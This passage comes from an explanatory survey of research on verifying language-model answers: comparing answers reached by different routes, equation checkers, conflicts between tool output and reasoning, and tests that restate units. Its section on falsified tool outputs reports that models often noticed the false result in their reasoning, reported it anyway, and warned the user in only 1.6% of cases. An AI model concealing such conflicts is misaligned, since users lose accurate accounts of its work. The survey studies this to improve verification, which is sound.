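Madhwal and colleagues use a "reliability multiplier" to summarize the value of agreement between the routes. They divide the number of correct direct answers that match the second route's answer by the number of correct direct answers that don't. GPT-5.1's multiplier on CRAG was 12.4, which might suggest that an answer is 12 times as trustworthy when the routes agree.

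It means nothing of the kind, because wrong answers don't enter the calculation. In the notation of the previous section, where e is the error rate and f the false-alarm rate,

reliability multiplier = (1 − e)(1 − f) / [(1 − e)f] = (1 − f) / f

The error rate cancels out, and the same-error rate, s, does not appear. A multiplier of 12.4 means only that the second route disagreed with about 7.5% of the right answers.

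If a model gets half of 1,000 questions wrong and always gives the same answer on both routes, all 500 right answers fall in the agreeing group and none in the other, so the multiplier is infinite. Yet half of the agreeing answers are wrong, the same share as before the check. If the routes instead differ on a random 2% of both right and wrong first answers, the multiplier is 490/10, or 49, but agreement still gives no information about whether the first answer is right.

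The published results also show that a high multiplier doesn't guarantee that the check catches most errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest multiplier, 50.2, on the Mintaka dataset, but disagreement caught only 30% of the errors there. Llama-3.3-70B had a multiplier of 10.2 on Bamboogle, where the check caught 90%.

Users need to know how often an answer is wrong when both routes agree on it. For GPT-5.1 on CRAG, the published rates imply that the routes agreed on 133 questions and that about 34 of those answers (26%) were wrong, compared with 35% of all its direct answers. Agreement reduced the odds of error by a factor of about 1.6 in that case and about nine for Llama-3.3-70B on Bamboogle.

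Madhwal and colleagues also report that accuracy and agreement rise together across models and datasets, with a correlation of up to 0.98. Much of this correlation arises because two right answers to a question usually match, so a model that is right more often will agree with itself more often, even if its remaining errors repeat on every route. The correlation compares models and datasets, so a user can't rely on it to decide which of one model's answers to trust.

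### What to do with a flag

A disagreement doesn't show which answer is right. In an analysis of GPT-5.1's disagreements, both the direct and the assistive answer were wrong in 67% of cases. Only the assistive answer was right in 15%, and only the direct answer in 18%. Switching to the assistive answer after every disagreement would have lost slightly more correct answers than it gained. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures were almost the same. For these models, a disagreement is a good reason to look the answer up, but not to prefer the other route.

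Another difficulty is that an ordinary user needs a source of sub-questions. Madhwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, write its own, then checked 120 of the lists by hand and judged 103 (86%) valid. The other 14% could cause many false alarms if the first route is already accurate. If the first route is wrong on 10% of questions, and the second repeats 30% of those errors and disagrees with 5% of the correct answers, about 61% of disagreements mark real errors. If 14% of the lists are also faulty and each faulty list leads to a different answer, that share falls to about 31%.

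GPT-5.1 may not have relied on recall alone for its direct answers, either. Madhwal and colleagues ran it at a medium reasoning setting, so it could have worked through steps before answering. Its two routes were probably more alike than those of a model that answered immediately.

Most of the questions ask for something other than a quantity, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. When the answers are numbers other than dates, the judge model accepts a difference of up to 5% or 0.5, whichever is larger. That is reasonable for a count of home runs, but it would treat 0.2 and 0.6 as the same answer, even though one is three times the other.

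### Arithmetic and mathematics problems

In an earlier experiment that used only arithmetic, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer to a calculation stays the same when one step is replaced by the model's own result for that step. They called this compositional consistency in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*. For (2 × 3) + (6/2), they would first ask the model for 2 × 3. If it answered 6, they would then ask for 6 + (6/2) and compare the result with its answer to the original expression.

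One experiment tested several OpenAI models on 400 generated nested expressions with numbers from 1 to 999. The models had to answer without written working. A case counted as consistent only if the model got the smaller step right and its two totals matched. Even the best models, GPT-4 and the earlier davinci-003, were consistent less than half the time. In 90% of the inconsistent cases, the model had solved the smaller step correctly but gave two different totals.

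These models are long out of date, and a calculator now removes most such errors. The experiment still shows that a model can produce a correct intermediate result but fail to use it in a direct answer, an error that decomposition can expose. However, replacing a single step leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged, so a mistake in 6/2 could easily appear in both totals.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration*, ran a closer equivalent of the two-route check on mathematics problems. They used open models that normally reason at length before writing a solution. To get a second answer, they inserted a sentence saying that the thinking was finished, so that the model went straight to the solution. The model could still write out solution steps, so the experiment compared a long derivation with a short one rather than derivation with recall.

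One experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model compared two ways of checking the answer from a long derivation, using either a second long derivation or a short one. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, matching answers were wrong 4.90% of the time with a second long derivation and 4.06% with a short one. On MATH500, which has harder problems, the rates were 5.23% and 3.68%. The model's long derivations were wrong about 12% of the time on both sets, so the error rate among matching answers was less than half as high with either check, and a little lower still when the check took a different route, the short derivation.

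Wu and colleagues define the rate as a share of the matching answers, but these percentages look like shares of all answers. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, they report 1.67% and 1.25%. With eight attempts per problem, those are exactly 4 and 3 out of 240 answers. The short derivations were right on only 23% of these problems, so the number of matching answers must have been far below 240.

If the percentages are shares of all answers, dividing them by the model's error rate gives the same-error rate. That rate would be about 42% for a second long derivation and 30% for a short one on MATH500, and 40% and 33% on GSM8K. The short route would still repeat fewer errors, but it would also match fewer right answers, because it is less accurate on both sets. The error rate among matching answers would then be higher than reported, and the advantage of changing routes could shrink or disappear.

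When the answers differed, Wu and colleagues showed the model both, told it that one or both were wrong, and had it reason again. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on AIME24 rose from 63% to 72%, compared with 65% for a majority vote among three long derivations. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, however, the vote was slightly better, at 88.0% against 87.8%.

A second attempt is more likely to correct a mathematical mistake than one of GPT-5.1's factual errors, because a mathematics problem usually contains all the information needed to solve it. More reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as the population of a district.

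More reasoning can also make the remaining errors harder to detect by sampling. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning users can switch on or off. Because the model stays the same, differences in training can't explain the results. For each problem, Althoubi took the wrong answers from eight attempts and calculated the chance that two picked at random were the same.

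For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, that chance was 38% with reasoning off and 51% with it on. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 30% to 49%. It rose in all ten comparisons, across five datasets and both model sizes. With reasoning on, the models got fewer problems wrong, and those problems were harder, which could have produced the increase by itself. But when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, the chance still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

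These figures leave out cases where one of the two attempts is right, so they are not same-error rates. Reasoning made such cases more common. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts succeeded fell from 37% to 14%. A user who samples a reasoning model several times will therefore see fewer errors, but when two attempts are both wrong, they are more likely to agree.

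## Experiments in which a tool's result and the model's own answer conflict

A language model that can run code can write a program to do its arithmetic, then use the output in its answer. This prevents arithmetic slips, but not errors from a misread question, a wrong formula or a wrong input, such as a bad guess in a Fermi estimate. A search may not correct a wrong input either, because it may return the same page that misled the model in training.

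*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) attributes most errors in the output of tools like code interpreters to the input. Badly formed code usually triggers an error message that the model can use to fix the code, but a valid program with the wrong formula returns a number with nothing to mark it as wrong.

A model that reasons and also runs code can get two different numbers for the same question. The difference signals a possible error, but the user may never see it because the model chooses one number before it replies.

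### Words, code and backward checks

Some early methods compared the two routes on purpose. MathPrompter, which Imani, Du and Shrivastava published in 2023, replaces the numbers in a word problem with letters. The model then writes an algebraic formula and a Python function for the problem, and the method evaluates both on several sets of random values. If the results match, it puts the original numbers back in.

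The random values guard against accidental agreement. Suppose a shop sells *a* pens at *b* dollars each and takes *c* dollars off the total. The right formula is *a* × *b* − *c*. The formula *a* × (*b* − *c*), which takes the discount off every pen, gives the same result if the customer buys one pen, but a different result for almost any random values. The method still fails if the model misreads the discount before writing the formula and the program, because both will then contain the same mistake.

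Also in 2023, Zhao, Xie and colleagues had a model solve a problem once in words and once in code, then choose between the two solutions if they differed. Choosing can help only when at least one solution is right.

In a backward check from the same period, Weng, Zhu and colleagues hid one of the numbers in the problem, told the model to assume its answer was correct, and asked it to recover the hidden number. Suppose 12 pens cost $3 each, with $1 off the total, and the model wrongly answers $24 because it took the dollar off every pen. If the $3 is then hidden and the model reads the problem correctly this time, it gets (24 + 1)/12, or about $2.08 per pen, which doesn't match the original $3. If it repeats the misreading, it gets 24/12 + 1 = 3, and the wrong answer passes the check.

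Models can be less accurate with a tool than without one. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave three models school word problems from GSM8K, most of them with added text that was related to the problem but didn't help solve it. GPT-4.1 mini got 90.7% right by reasoning in words and 76.6% right with a calculator. Qwen3-32B got 91.4% and 75.8%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B got 85.4% and 52.1%. GPT-4.1 mini had a similar gap on the original problems, so the added text wasn't the main cause.

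To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues also ran the models with a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful. Accuracy was 28 to 54 percentage points lower than with the same style of prompt and no tool. A working calculator recovered only 21 to 28 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the procedure for calling a tool lowers these models' accuracy more than the calculations raise it. The dummy may exaggerate that loss, because useless output can confuse a model in ways a working calculator doesn't, but this can't explain the overall gap in accuracy between answering in words and using the working calculator.

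That gap makes the calculator a poor check on the written answers. GPT-4.1 mini's written answers were wrong on 9.3% of the problems and its calculator answers on 23.4%, so on at least 14.1% of problems the written answer was right and the calculator answer wrong. Even if comparing the two caught every written error, the written answer would be wrong in at most 40% of the disagreements.

### Testing equations as the model writes them

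A program can also test the steps of an answer without producing a second answer. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a checker that picks out equations while the model is still writing, substitutes numbers for the variables, and compares the two sides. For example, if the model writes (x + 2)² = x² + 4, setting x to 1 gives 9 on the left and 5 on the right.

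When an equation fails, the checker deletes whatever the model wrote after it and adds a sentence, phrased as the model's own, stating that the line is wrong and giving the two values. The model has to find the correction itself. The checker can interrupt up to three times per question.

Elimelech and colleagues tested the checker on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each problem:

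| Model | Correct without checker | Correct with checker | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

They also ran the checker on finished answers from the runs that hadn't used it. It found a violation in 22–72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. When the checker could interrupt, the models correctly solved 21–51% of the problems where it had flagged a wrong answer. This overstates the checker's benefit, because a model that solves a problem only some of the time may succeed on another attempt anyway. Accuracy across all flagged answers, right and wrong, rose by only 6 to 10 percentage points, which suggests that some right answers became wrong.

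A violation is weak evidence that the final answer is wrong. The checker flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only 37.6% of all its answers were wrong. Even if the checker caught 72% of the wrong answers, the highest rate for any model, only about half of the flagged answers would be wrong. Some of the correct answers it flagged probably contained a false equation that the model later corrected. The checker can also reject a valid step because it tests each equation without the rest of the problem. For example, √(x²) = x is true in a problem where x is positive, but it fails at x = −1.

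These false alarms add little work when the model only has to redo a line. The method used 6–7% more tokens, and each check took about 25 milliseconds of CPU time. False alarms would add much more work if a person had to investigate each one.

The checker doesn't use the problem statement, so it misses misreadings, wrong strategies and correct calculations from a wrong starting point. For example, it can't detect that the pressure in the calculation of the atmosphere's mass is in hectopascals instead of pascals, because the equation 1,013 × (5.1 × 10^14) / 9.81 = 5.3 × 10^16 is correct apart from rounding.

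### Correct results that models ignored

In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model's written reasoning contradicts the output of its own code. They studied open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to write and run Python while solving mathematics problems. They used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions for conflicts between the reasoning and the code output, and to record which one the model being studied followed in each conflict.

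Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a conflict, and in more than half of the conflicts the model kept its own result. One problem asked for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The squared distance is x² + (x²/2 − 9)², which has a minimum of 17 when x² is 16. The program returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by reasoning.

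Xu and colleagues use the term "Tool Ignored" for errors in which the code returns the right result but the model still answers wrongly. When they looked more closely at four models on four sets of problems, these made up at least 15% of the errors for every combination of model and problem set.

A conflict's value as a warning also depends on how often conflicts occur in correct solutions. Xu and colleagues show that rate only in a bar chart without numerical values, so the following calculation uses assumed rates. The models' average accuracy ranged from 32% to 62%, so it assumes that half of all solutions are wrong, and that half of the wrong ones contain a conflict. If 10% of correct solutions also contain one, 83% of conflicts mark a wrong answer. If 30% do, that share falls to 63%. If 50% do, conflicts are equally common in correct and wrong solutions, so they don't help identify wrong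 answers.

The auditing model was also given the correct answer and the final answer of the model it was auditing. This may have made it more likely to find a contradiction in a wrong solution than in a right one. If so, conflicts would be less informative to a user who doesn't know the correct answer than the results suggest.

Xu and colleagues then tried to improve how the model chose between the two results. For each token of the program, they took the highest probability that the model gave to any token at that point. They averaged these probabilities with a geometric mean, which a few very uncertain tokens can lower sharply. If the average was at least 0.96, they inserted a sentence to tell the model to believe the program's output. Otherwise, they inserted one to tell it to reconsider its code and reasoning.

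This raised each model's average accuracy across five sets of problems by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell when the threshold was so low that the models always trusted the output. The computer ran the code correctly, but the code itself was evidently wrong often enough that following it every time wasn't the best rule.

### False results that models accepted

Earlier experiments had found that models deferred too easily. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked six models 1,294 questions, first without help and then with a document that contained either the right answer or an altered one. Most of the answers were quantities, such as drug doses and Olympic records, and many of these were altered to values between a tenth and ten times the true one. When the model knew the right answer and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 31%.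 When only the document was right, both followed it about 90% of the time, so deferring also corrected many of their errors.

The further a document's value was from a model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. GPT-4o still answered 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but it answered 45 mg when the document gave 45 mg. A model that rejects only implausible values will therefore repeat plausible errors, which readers are also least likely to notice.

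In the *ClashEval* experiments, each rise of 10 percentage points in the probability a model gave its own answer reduced the share of cases in which it followed the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the type of question. Wu and colleagues also tried picking whichever answer had the higher confidence, after adjusting for models' generally higher confidence when given a document. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75%, but it also raised the share of cases in which the model stuck to a wrong answer despite a correct document from 2.1% to 8.5%.

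*Tools Fail* gave models a broken calculator for 300 short arithmetic problems. Each result had a wrong digit, the wrong number of digits or the wrong sign. Models often copied the false result and invented a justification for it. Adding a short disclaimer that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify the tool's output, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning from 46% to 81%. GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 86% to 89%.

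Sun and colleagues found that the models' rejections of the calculator's results correlated more closely with the number of characters changed than with the size of the change in value. In *ClashEval*, by contrast, numerical distance mattered. The difference may arise because models have learned roughly how large a drug dose should be, but not how large the product of two arbitrary numbers should be.

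These models are all long out of date. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, ran a larger test on 14 newer ones. One part used 300 arithmetic problems, 50 each for addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. The models wrote Python code, and the experimenters altered every number in its output before returning it:

altered result = s × true result × r, or s × true result / r, where r = 1 + p/100

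Here s is +1 or −1, so half of the altered results had the wrong sign. For the smaller errors, p was between 1 and 100, so r was at most 2. For the larger errors, p was between 101 and 10,000, so r ranged from about 2 to 101. Smaller values of p were more likely in both ranges, and the typical factor was about 1.1 for the smaller errors and 11 for the larger ones. The same factor applied to every number the program printed for a given problem, however many times the model ran code.

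The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the model gave the altered number as its final answer. The override rate is the same share among problems that the model got right without a tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives the average for all 14 models and the results for five of them:

| Model | Correct without a tool | Adoption, smaller errors | Adoption, larger errors | Override, smaller errors |
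|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 91.1% | 19.2% | 9.8% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.3% | 48.4% | 37.6% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 54.7% | 60.2% |
| Average of 14 models | 85.3% | 35.5% | 24.5% | 33.5% |

Skill at arithmetic doesn't explain the spread. Muse-Glimmer-30B and GPT-5.4 nano were almost equally accurate without a tool, but GPT-5.4 nano accepted the smaller errors about 12 times as often. When the typical error grew from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 11, models accepted it only 11 percentage points less often on average.

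The sign made a much bigger difference. With the smaller errors, models adopted 56.3% of the altered results that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those that didn't. Few real mistakes turn a positive quantity negative, so the average of 35.5% understates how often models accept an ordinary wrong number. A wrong sign is also easy to spot without repeating the calculation. For example, a power of a positive number can't be negative.

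Adoption also varied with the operation, from 13% for addition to 57% for logarithms. Override rates were almost the same, at 13% and 58%, so even when the models could work out a logarithm without a tool, they reported a false one most of the time.

### Conflicts that never reach the user

Yang and colleagues also examined whether models that adopted a false result had noticed anything wrong. Two of the models, both versions of Qwen3, expose their full reasoning. When they adopted one of the smaller errors, their reasoning mentioned a conflict or problem with the output in 88% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, including complaints about rounding or formatting. In 73% and 64% of cases, respectively, the reasoning contained the correct value, but the model still reported the wrong one.

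The smaller model warned the user in none of 355 such cases, and the larger model in 12 of 173. Across all 14 models and both sizes of error, 7,520 final answers repeated a false result from the code, and only 119 of them (1.6%) contained a warning. So someone who reads only the final answer can't infer from a missing warning that the tool and the model agreed.

The experimenters then tried three extra instructions on six of the models. One told the model to compare the output with what it knew or could derive. Another told it to run a substantially different check if the two conflicted. The last told it to disclose any unresolved conflict. On average, the models adopted the smaller errors 40.2% of the time without an instruction, 31.2% with the instruction to compare, 30.4% with the instruction to run a different check and 38.6% with the instruction to disclose. None of the instructions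 reduced accuracy when the output was correct.

The averages don't show how much the effects differed between models. The instruction to compare cut adoption by GPT-5.4 mini from 49% to 24%, while the instruction to verify cut it only to 41%. For GPT-5.4 nano, the instruction to verify had the larger effect, cutting adoption from 60% to 31%, while the instruction to compare cut it to 53%. Adoption by Gemma-4-31B hardly changed with either instruction.

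A second calculation may not help if it goes through the same faulty tool. One of the problems asks for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. If the executor multiplies every result by 1.1, it returns 7.751. The model might check this with a different method, dividing the natural logarithm of 637.1 by that of 2.5, but the executor would multiply that result by 1.1 too and return 7.751 again. A backward check would reveal the error, because raising 2.5 to the power 7.751 should give 637.1 and the executor would return roughly 1,340. The model could also run a calculation with a known answer, such as 2 + 2, and see that the executor returns 4.4.

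The same experiments also tested web search by replacing the answer in the search results with a plausible wrong one. The 14 models adopted the wrong answer 68% of the time, and 56% of the time when they could answer correctly without searching. Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, adopted about half of the false answers on a set of 90 questions, with override rates of 33–40%. Many of these questions ask for names or dates, so the rates may not carry over to measurements.

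Tool results may also override a model's correct knowledge when nobody has tampered with the tools. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model real tools, including web search. Its accuracy on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA fell from 44.9% to 39.9%. They think that material from searches displaced correct knowledge, although they didn't test that explanation separately.

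### Why the two findings differ

Xu and colleagues found that models tend to stick with their own reasoning, while Yang and colleagues describe models that rely too much on tools. Their results conflict less than these descriptions do. An adoption rate of 35.5% means the models did not report the altered number in 64.5% of runs. They accepted more than half of the false results only when those results had the correct sign.

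Looking mainly at wrong answers can also exaggerate how often a model favors its own reasoning over a tool's result. Suppose a model's reasoning and code conflict 100 times, with the code right in 80 cases and the reasoning right in the other 20. If the model chooses between them at random, it will give on average 50 wrong answers, 40 from keeping faulty reasoning and 10 from following faulty code. The model then keeps its own reasoning in 80% of the wrong answers but in only half of all the conflicts.

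The conflicts also arose in different ways. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the computer ran the code correctly, but the model might have made a mistake in writing it, so doubting the output was sometimes reasonable. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the code was almost always right, and the error appeared only after it had run. To catch it, a model would have had to suspect that a computer had multiplied two numbers wrongly, something computers almost never do in ordinary use.

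Training and instructions probably widened the difference. The models in the audit had learned to mix code with long written solutions, so they had often reached their own result before the code's output arrived. The prompt for two of them called code results "only auxiliary" and let the model decide whether to believe them. The prompt in the altered-output experiments told the model to use the tool to solve the problem, and a model has little reason to work out a one-line calculation itself before using the tool.

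One comparison supports this last explanation. Yang and colleagues had the user state the same altered numbers in the prompt, with no tool available. Adoption across six models fell from 40.2% to 1.8%, and the override rate fell from 39.4% to 0.2%. Without an executor, the models presumably did the arithmetic themselves and found that the number was wrong. For search results, the same change made little difference, with adoption at 75% through the tool and 77% from the user. Models can't check a fact by recalculating it, as they can with a product, so a false fact is harder for them to reject whether it comes from a tool or a user. Yang and colleagues point out that the two versions also differed in more than who supplied the number, so this isn't a clean test of whether models trust tools more than people.

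General-purpose models can ignore correct results, too. In one test, Zhang and colleagues had the calculator return the final answer to the word problem regardless of what the model entered. GPT-4.1 mini still got 18% of the problems wrong. Some of those errors are understandable, because if the model enters 12 × 3 as an intermediate step and the calculator returns the final answer, 35, it is reasonable to reject that result.

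### Comparing the answers outside the model

A user can ask for an answer without tools in one call and with tools in another, then compare the two numbers with an ordinary program. This detects conflicts without relying on the model to report them. In the arithmetic experiments, the models were right 85.3% of the time without a tool, so a strict comparison would have flagged at least that share of the altered results. The models themselves warned users about only 1.6% of the false results they adopted.

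But this comparison would raise many false alarms if the tool were working normally. The answer without a tool was wrong 14.7% of the time, and each of those errors would flag a correct tool-assisted answer. If the executor returned a false number once in 1,000 calculations, there would be about 147 false alarms for every real one. A looser tolerance would remove false alarms caused by small errors, but it would also miss the smaller alterations.

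For plain arithmetic, it makes more sense to trust the executor and focus on what goes into it. Comparing its result with the model's own answer is more useful for word problems and questions about real quantities, where the model has to choose a formula and its inputs. In those cases, each call should start from the original question, because a second call that receives the first one's formula will repeat any mistake in it.

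## Experiments that restate a quantity in other units and notations

A user who doesn't know the answer to a question may still know how the answer should change when the question changes. The shortest route between two towns on a large map is hard to verify, but if every road runs both ways, the shortest route back must be equally long. A program that gives 40 km one way and 37 km the other has made at least one mistake. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced this kind of check in *Metamorphic Testing*, using shortest paths as an example. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, runs the program on both versions, and looks for that effect. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that one rule for how the output should change can be used in any number of tests without an answer key.

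As with the random-input tests described earlier, a mistake that affects both outputs alike goes undetected. For example, a program that reports centimetres as metres passes any test that only doubles a length, so the tester has to change the units to expose the error.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 561,000 such tests on three language models that are now out of date. Most of the tests changed the wording of a text. The model's first answer was wrong in about 37% of all tests. It failed the test in 10% and passed in the other 27%, so the tests detected just over a quarter of the wrong answers. In another 11%, the model failed although its first answer was right. Rewording can also change the meaning by accident. One change turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about its "apitpul".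 When Cho and colleagues read 967 of the failures, they found a real fault in 62%. Restating a number avoids this ambiguity, because 3.3 metres and 330 centimetres are the same length.

### The same problem in several notations

Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, generated 3,600 short word problems with exact answers. Each had a plain wording, and many also had versions that wrote the same quantities differently, which made 8,600 prompts in all. There were 1,000 rewritten prompts of each of five kinds:

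- decimals and fractions (0.5 and 1/2)
- ordinary and scientific notation (8,230 and 8.23 × 10^3)
- percentages and decimals (25% and 0.25)
- digits and words (12 and twelve)
- larger and smaller units (2 m and 200 cm)

When the units changed, the question still asked for the answer in the original unit. Atta-Duncan tested four open models, one of them at two levels of compression, for a total of five systems.

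The prompt asked for a final line with a number and a unit. The first scores were misleading because the scoring program could read 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10^4. On the problems in scientific notation, it marked between 0.5% and 34.7% of answers right. Atta-Duncan then added a few fixed formatting corrections, and the range rose to 88.6–99.6%. For Mistral Small 4, the number marked right rose from 5 to 996 out of 1,000. Most of the remaining failures were Qwen responses that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Any program that compares two routes can likewise flag correct answers if it can't read one of the notations.

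With the corrected scoring, the five systems got 96.9–99.6% of the problems right in the plain wording and 84.8–98.1% right in every wording. Number words made almost no difference, while fractions lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points for the Qwen models and by 9 for Mistral Small 4. Changing the units caused the largest drop, mainly in one model.

### Errors by exact powers of ten

In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the model must give the total length in metres. Mistral Small 4 multiplied 11 by 330 and correctly wrote 3,630 centimetres, but gave its final answer as 3,630 metres. The right answer is 36.3 metres.

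On the 1,000 problems with a version in smaller units, Mistral Small 4 answered 98.0% correctly in the plain wording and 69.9% correctly in the smaller units. Of its 301 errors in the smaller units, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000.

A power-of-ten ratio between two answers strongly suggests a missed conversion, because metric units differ by powers of ten. A missed conversion moves the decimal point but keeps the same digits, as with 3,630 and 36.3, while most other mistakes change the digits. For example, adding 11 and 330 instead of multiplying them gives 341 instead of 3,630. If a wrong answer were equally likely to start with any three digits, they would match the right answer's about once in 900 times.

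The ratio doesn't identify the exact mistake, however. The conversions in these problems involve only factors of 100 and 1,000, so a model that skips the conversion can't be off by a factor of 10. The 96 errors of that size must have another cause, such as dividing by 100 instead of 1,000 or misplacing a decimal point. Mistakes with other units produce other ratios, such as 60 for minutes and seconds or about 1.1 for metric and American short tons. A user whose two answers disagree can divide one by the other and compare the result with a list of conversion factors to get an idea of what went wrong, though this won't show which answer is correct.

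The errors were also concentrated in certain types of problem. After the change of units, Mistral Small 4 got 98.0% of the problems about adding two volumes right, but only 44.3% of those about repeated lengths, like the boards. The other four systems got 97.1–99.9% of all the changed versions right. Mistral Small 4 typically answered the changed versions in about 11 tokens, while the Qwen models used 168 to 205, so they may have done better because they wrote out the conversion.

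*How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?* (2026) found a similar weakness in calculations of the mass of carbon in the soil under a given area. Six model configurations were almost always right in the usual units, but their accuracy fell by about 22 to 45 percentage points when the same quantities were in equivalent units. For example, 78 tonnes of carbon per hectare is the same as 7.8 kilograms per square metre.

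### What checks of units and size can catch

A dimensional check tests whether both sides of an equation describe the same kind of quantity. In the calculation of the atmosphere's mass, it catches a failure to divide by g, because the result is in newtons instead of kilograms. It doesn't catch the hectopascal slip, because hectopascals and pascals are both units of pressure. *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) describes a program that treats mismatched dimensions as a severe error but leaves the user to decide what to do when the dimensions match and only the scale factors differ.

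Software can also attach a unit to every number and do the conversions itself, such as turning 3,630 centimetres into 36.3 metres. This would prevent a model from changing the unit without converting the number. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (2026), which develops the theory behind such software, cites an earlier survey that found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems. But the method depends on the first label being correct, so it would still miss the hectopascal slip.

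Factors without units also escape a dimensional check. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) gives the example of sunlight, whose intensity at a distance r from the Sun is

I = P / (4πr²)

where P is the Sun's power, about 4 × 10^26 watts. At Earth's distance of 1.5 × 10^11 metres, this gives about 1,400 watts per square metre. Without the 4π, the result is about 18,000, still in watts per square metre. A metamorphic test that doubles the distance doesn't help, because the intensity falls to a quarter with either formula. A check of plausible size does, because a square metre facing the midday Sun receives roughly a kilowatt. But the same check would probably accept 700 watts, which is half the right answer.

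Bounds from the problem can be tighter than those from general knowledge. Each of the carpenter's boards is between 3 and 4 metres long, so the total length of 11 boards must be between 33 and 44 metres, which rules out 3,630. Some bounds limit the answer on only one side. Three quarters of a 2-litre container can't be 1,500 litres, but the container's capacity doesn't rule out 0.15 litres, which is ten times too small.

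*Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) shows how a conversion can go wrong when a model passes values to other software. The model read values from published graphs, and a separate program converted them to a standard form. One paper's graph showed the square of a coupling, a measure of how strongly particles interact. Sometimes both the model and the program took the square root, and sometimes neither did. Either mistake caused an error of about eight orders of magnitude, although the model had read the graph correctly. The developers then required the model to return the values exactly as plotted and left the conversion to the program. The error on that paper fell to 0.04 orders of magnitude.

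The program also checked whether the values were a plausible size for the quantity the model had named. Three papers triggered this check. After the conversion was corrected, the values from two of them were within 0.2 orders of magnitude of the reference values. Those from the third were still off by 3.4 orders of magnitude because the model had extracted the data incorrectly.

None of these checks would catch the earlier mistake about the troposphere, because the mass of the whole atmosphere has the right dimensions and a plausible size.

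### Why most of the flags were false alarms

If a user flags every problem on which a system's answers differ between wordings, or on which an answer is unreadable, the rates that Atta-Duncan published imply the following counts out of 3,600 problems:

| System | Plain answer wrong | Problems flagged | Flags with a wrong plain answer | Same wrong answer in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 132 | 24 | 3 |
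| Qwen3.5-9B, more compressed | 19 | 208 | 19 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, less compressed | 19 | 234 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 | 69 | 14 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 112 | 537 | 102 | 10 |
| Total | 192 | 1,180 | 178 | 14 |

The detection rate was 93%, much higher than in the tests that reworded text. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 plain answers to the unflagged problems were wrong, compared with about 11 in 1,000 before the check. Some of the detected errors may be Qwen responses that ran out of space, which a user would notice anyway. Mistral Small 4 had no such responses, and its detection rate was still 91%.

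Only 15% of the flags mark a wrong plain answer, because few plain answers were wrong and the rewritten problems were harder. When the units were changed, Mistral Small 4 went from right to wrong 288 times and from wrong to right only seven times. For these problems, at most about one flag in 15 marked a wrong plain answer.

The result is very different if the harder version comes first. Suppose a document gives its lengths in centimetres and the user checks Mistral's answer by asking again in metres. The second answer would expose at least 288 of the 301 errors, with only seven false alarms. But the user would need a program that converts the lengths correctly, and it would be simpler to use that program to convert every length before asking the first time.

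Atta-Duncan also compared restating with rewording on 120 of the problems, with three calls for each method. Restating used the plain problem, a version with fractions, and a version with other units or percentages. Rewording used the plain problem and two rewordings that kept the numbers unchanged. All five systems answered each version with and without random sampling, so each method produced 1,200 sets of three answers.

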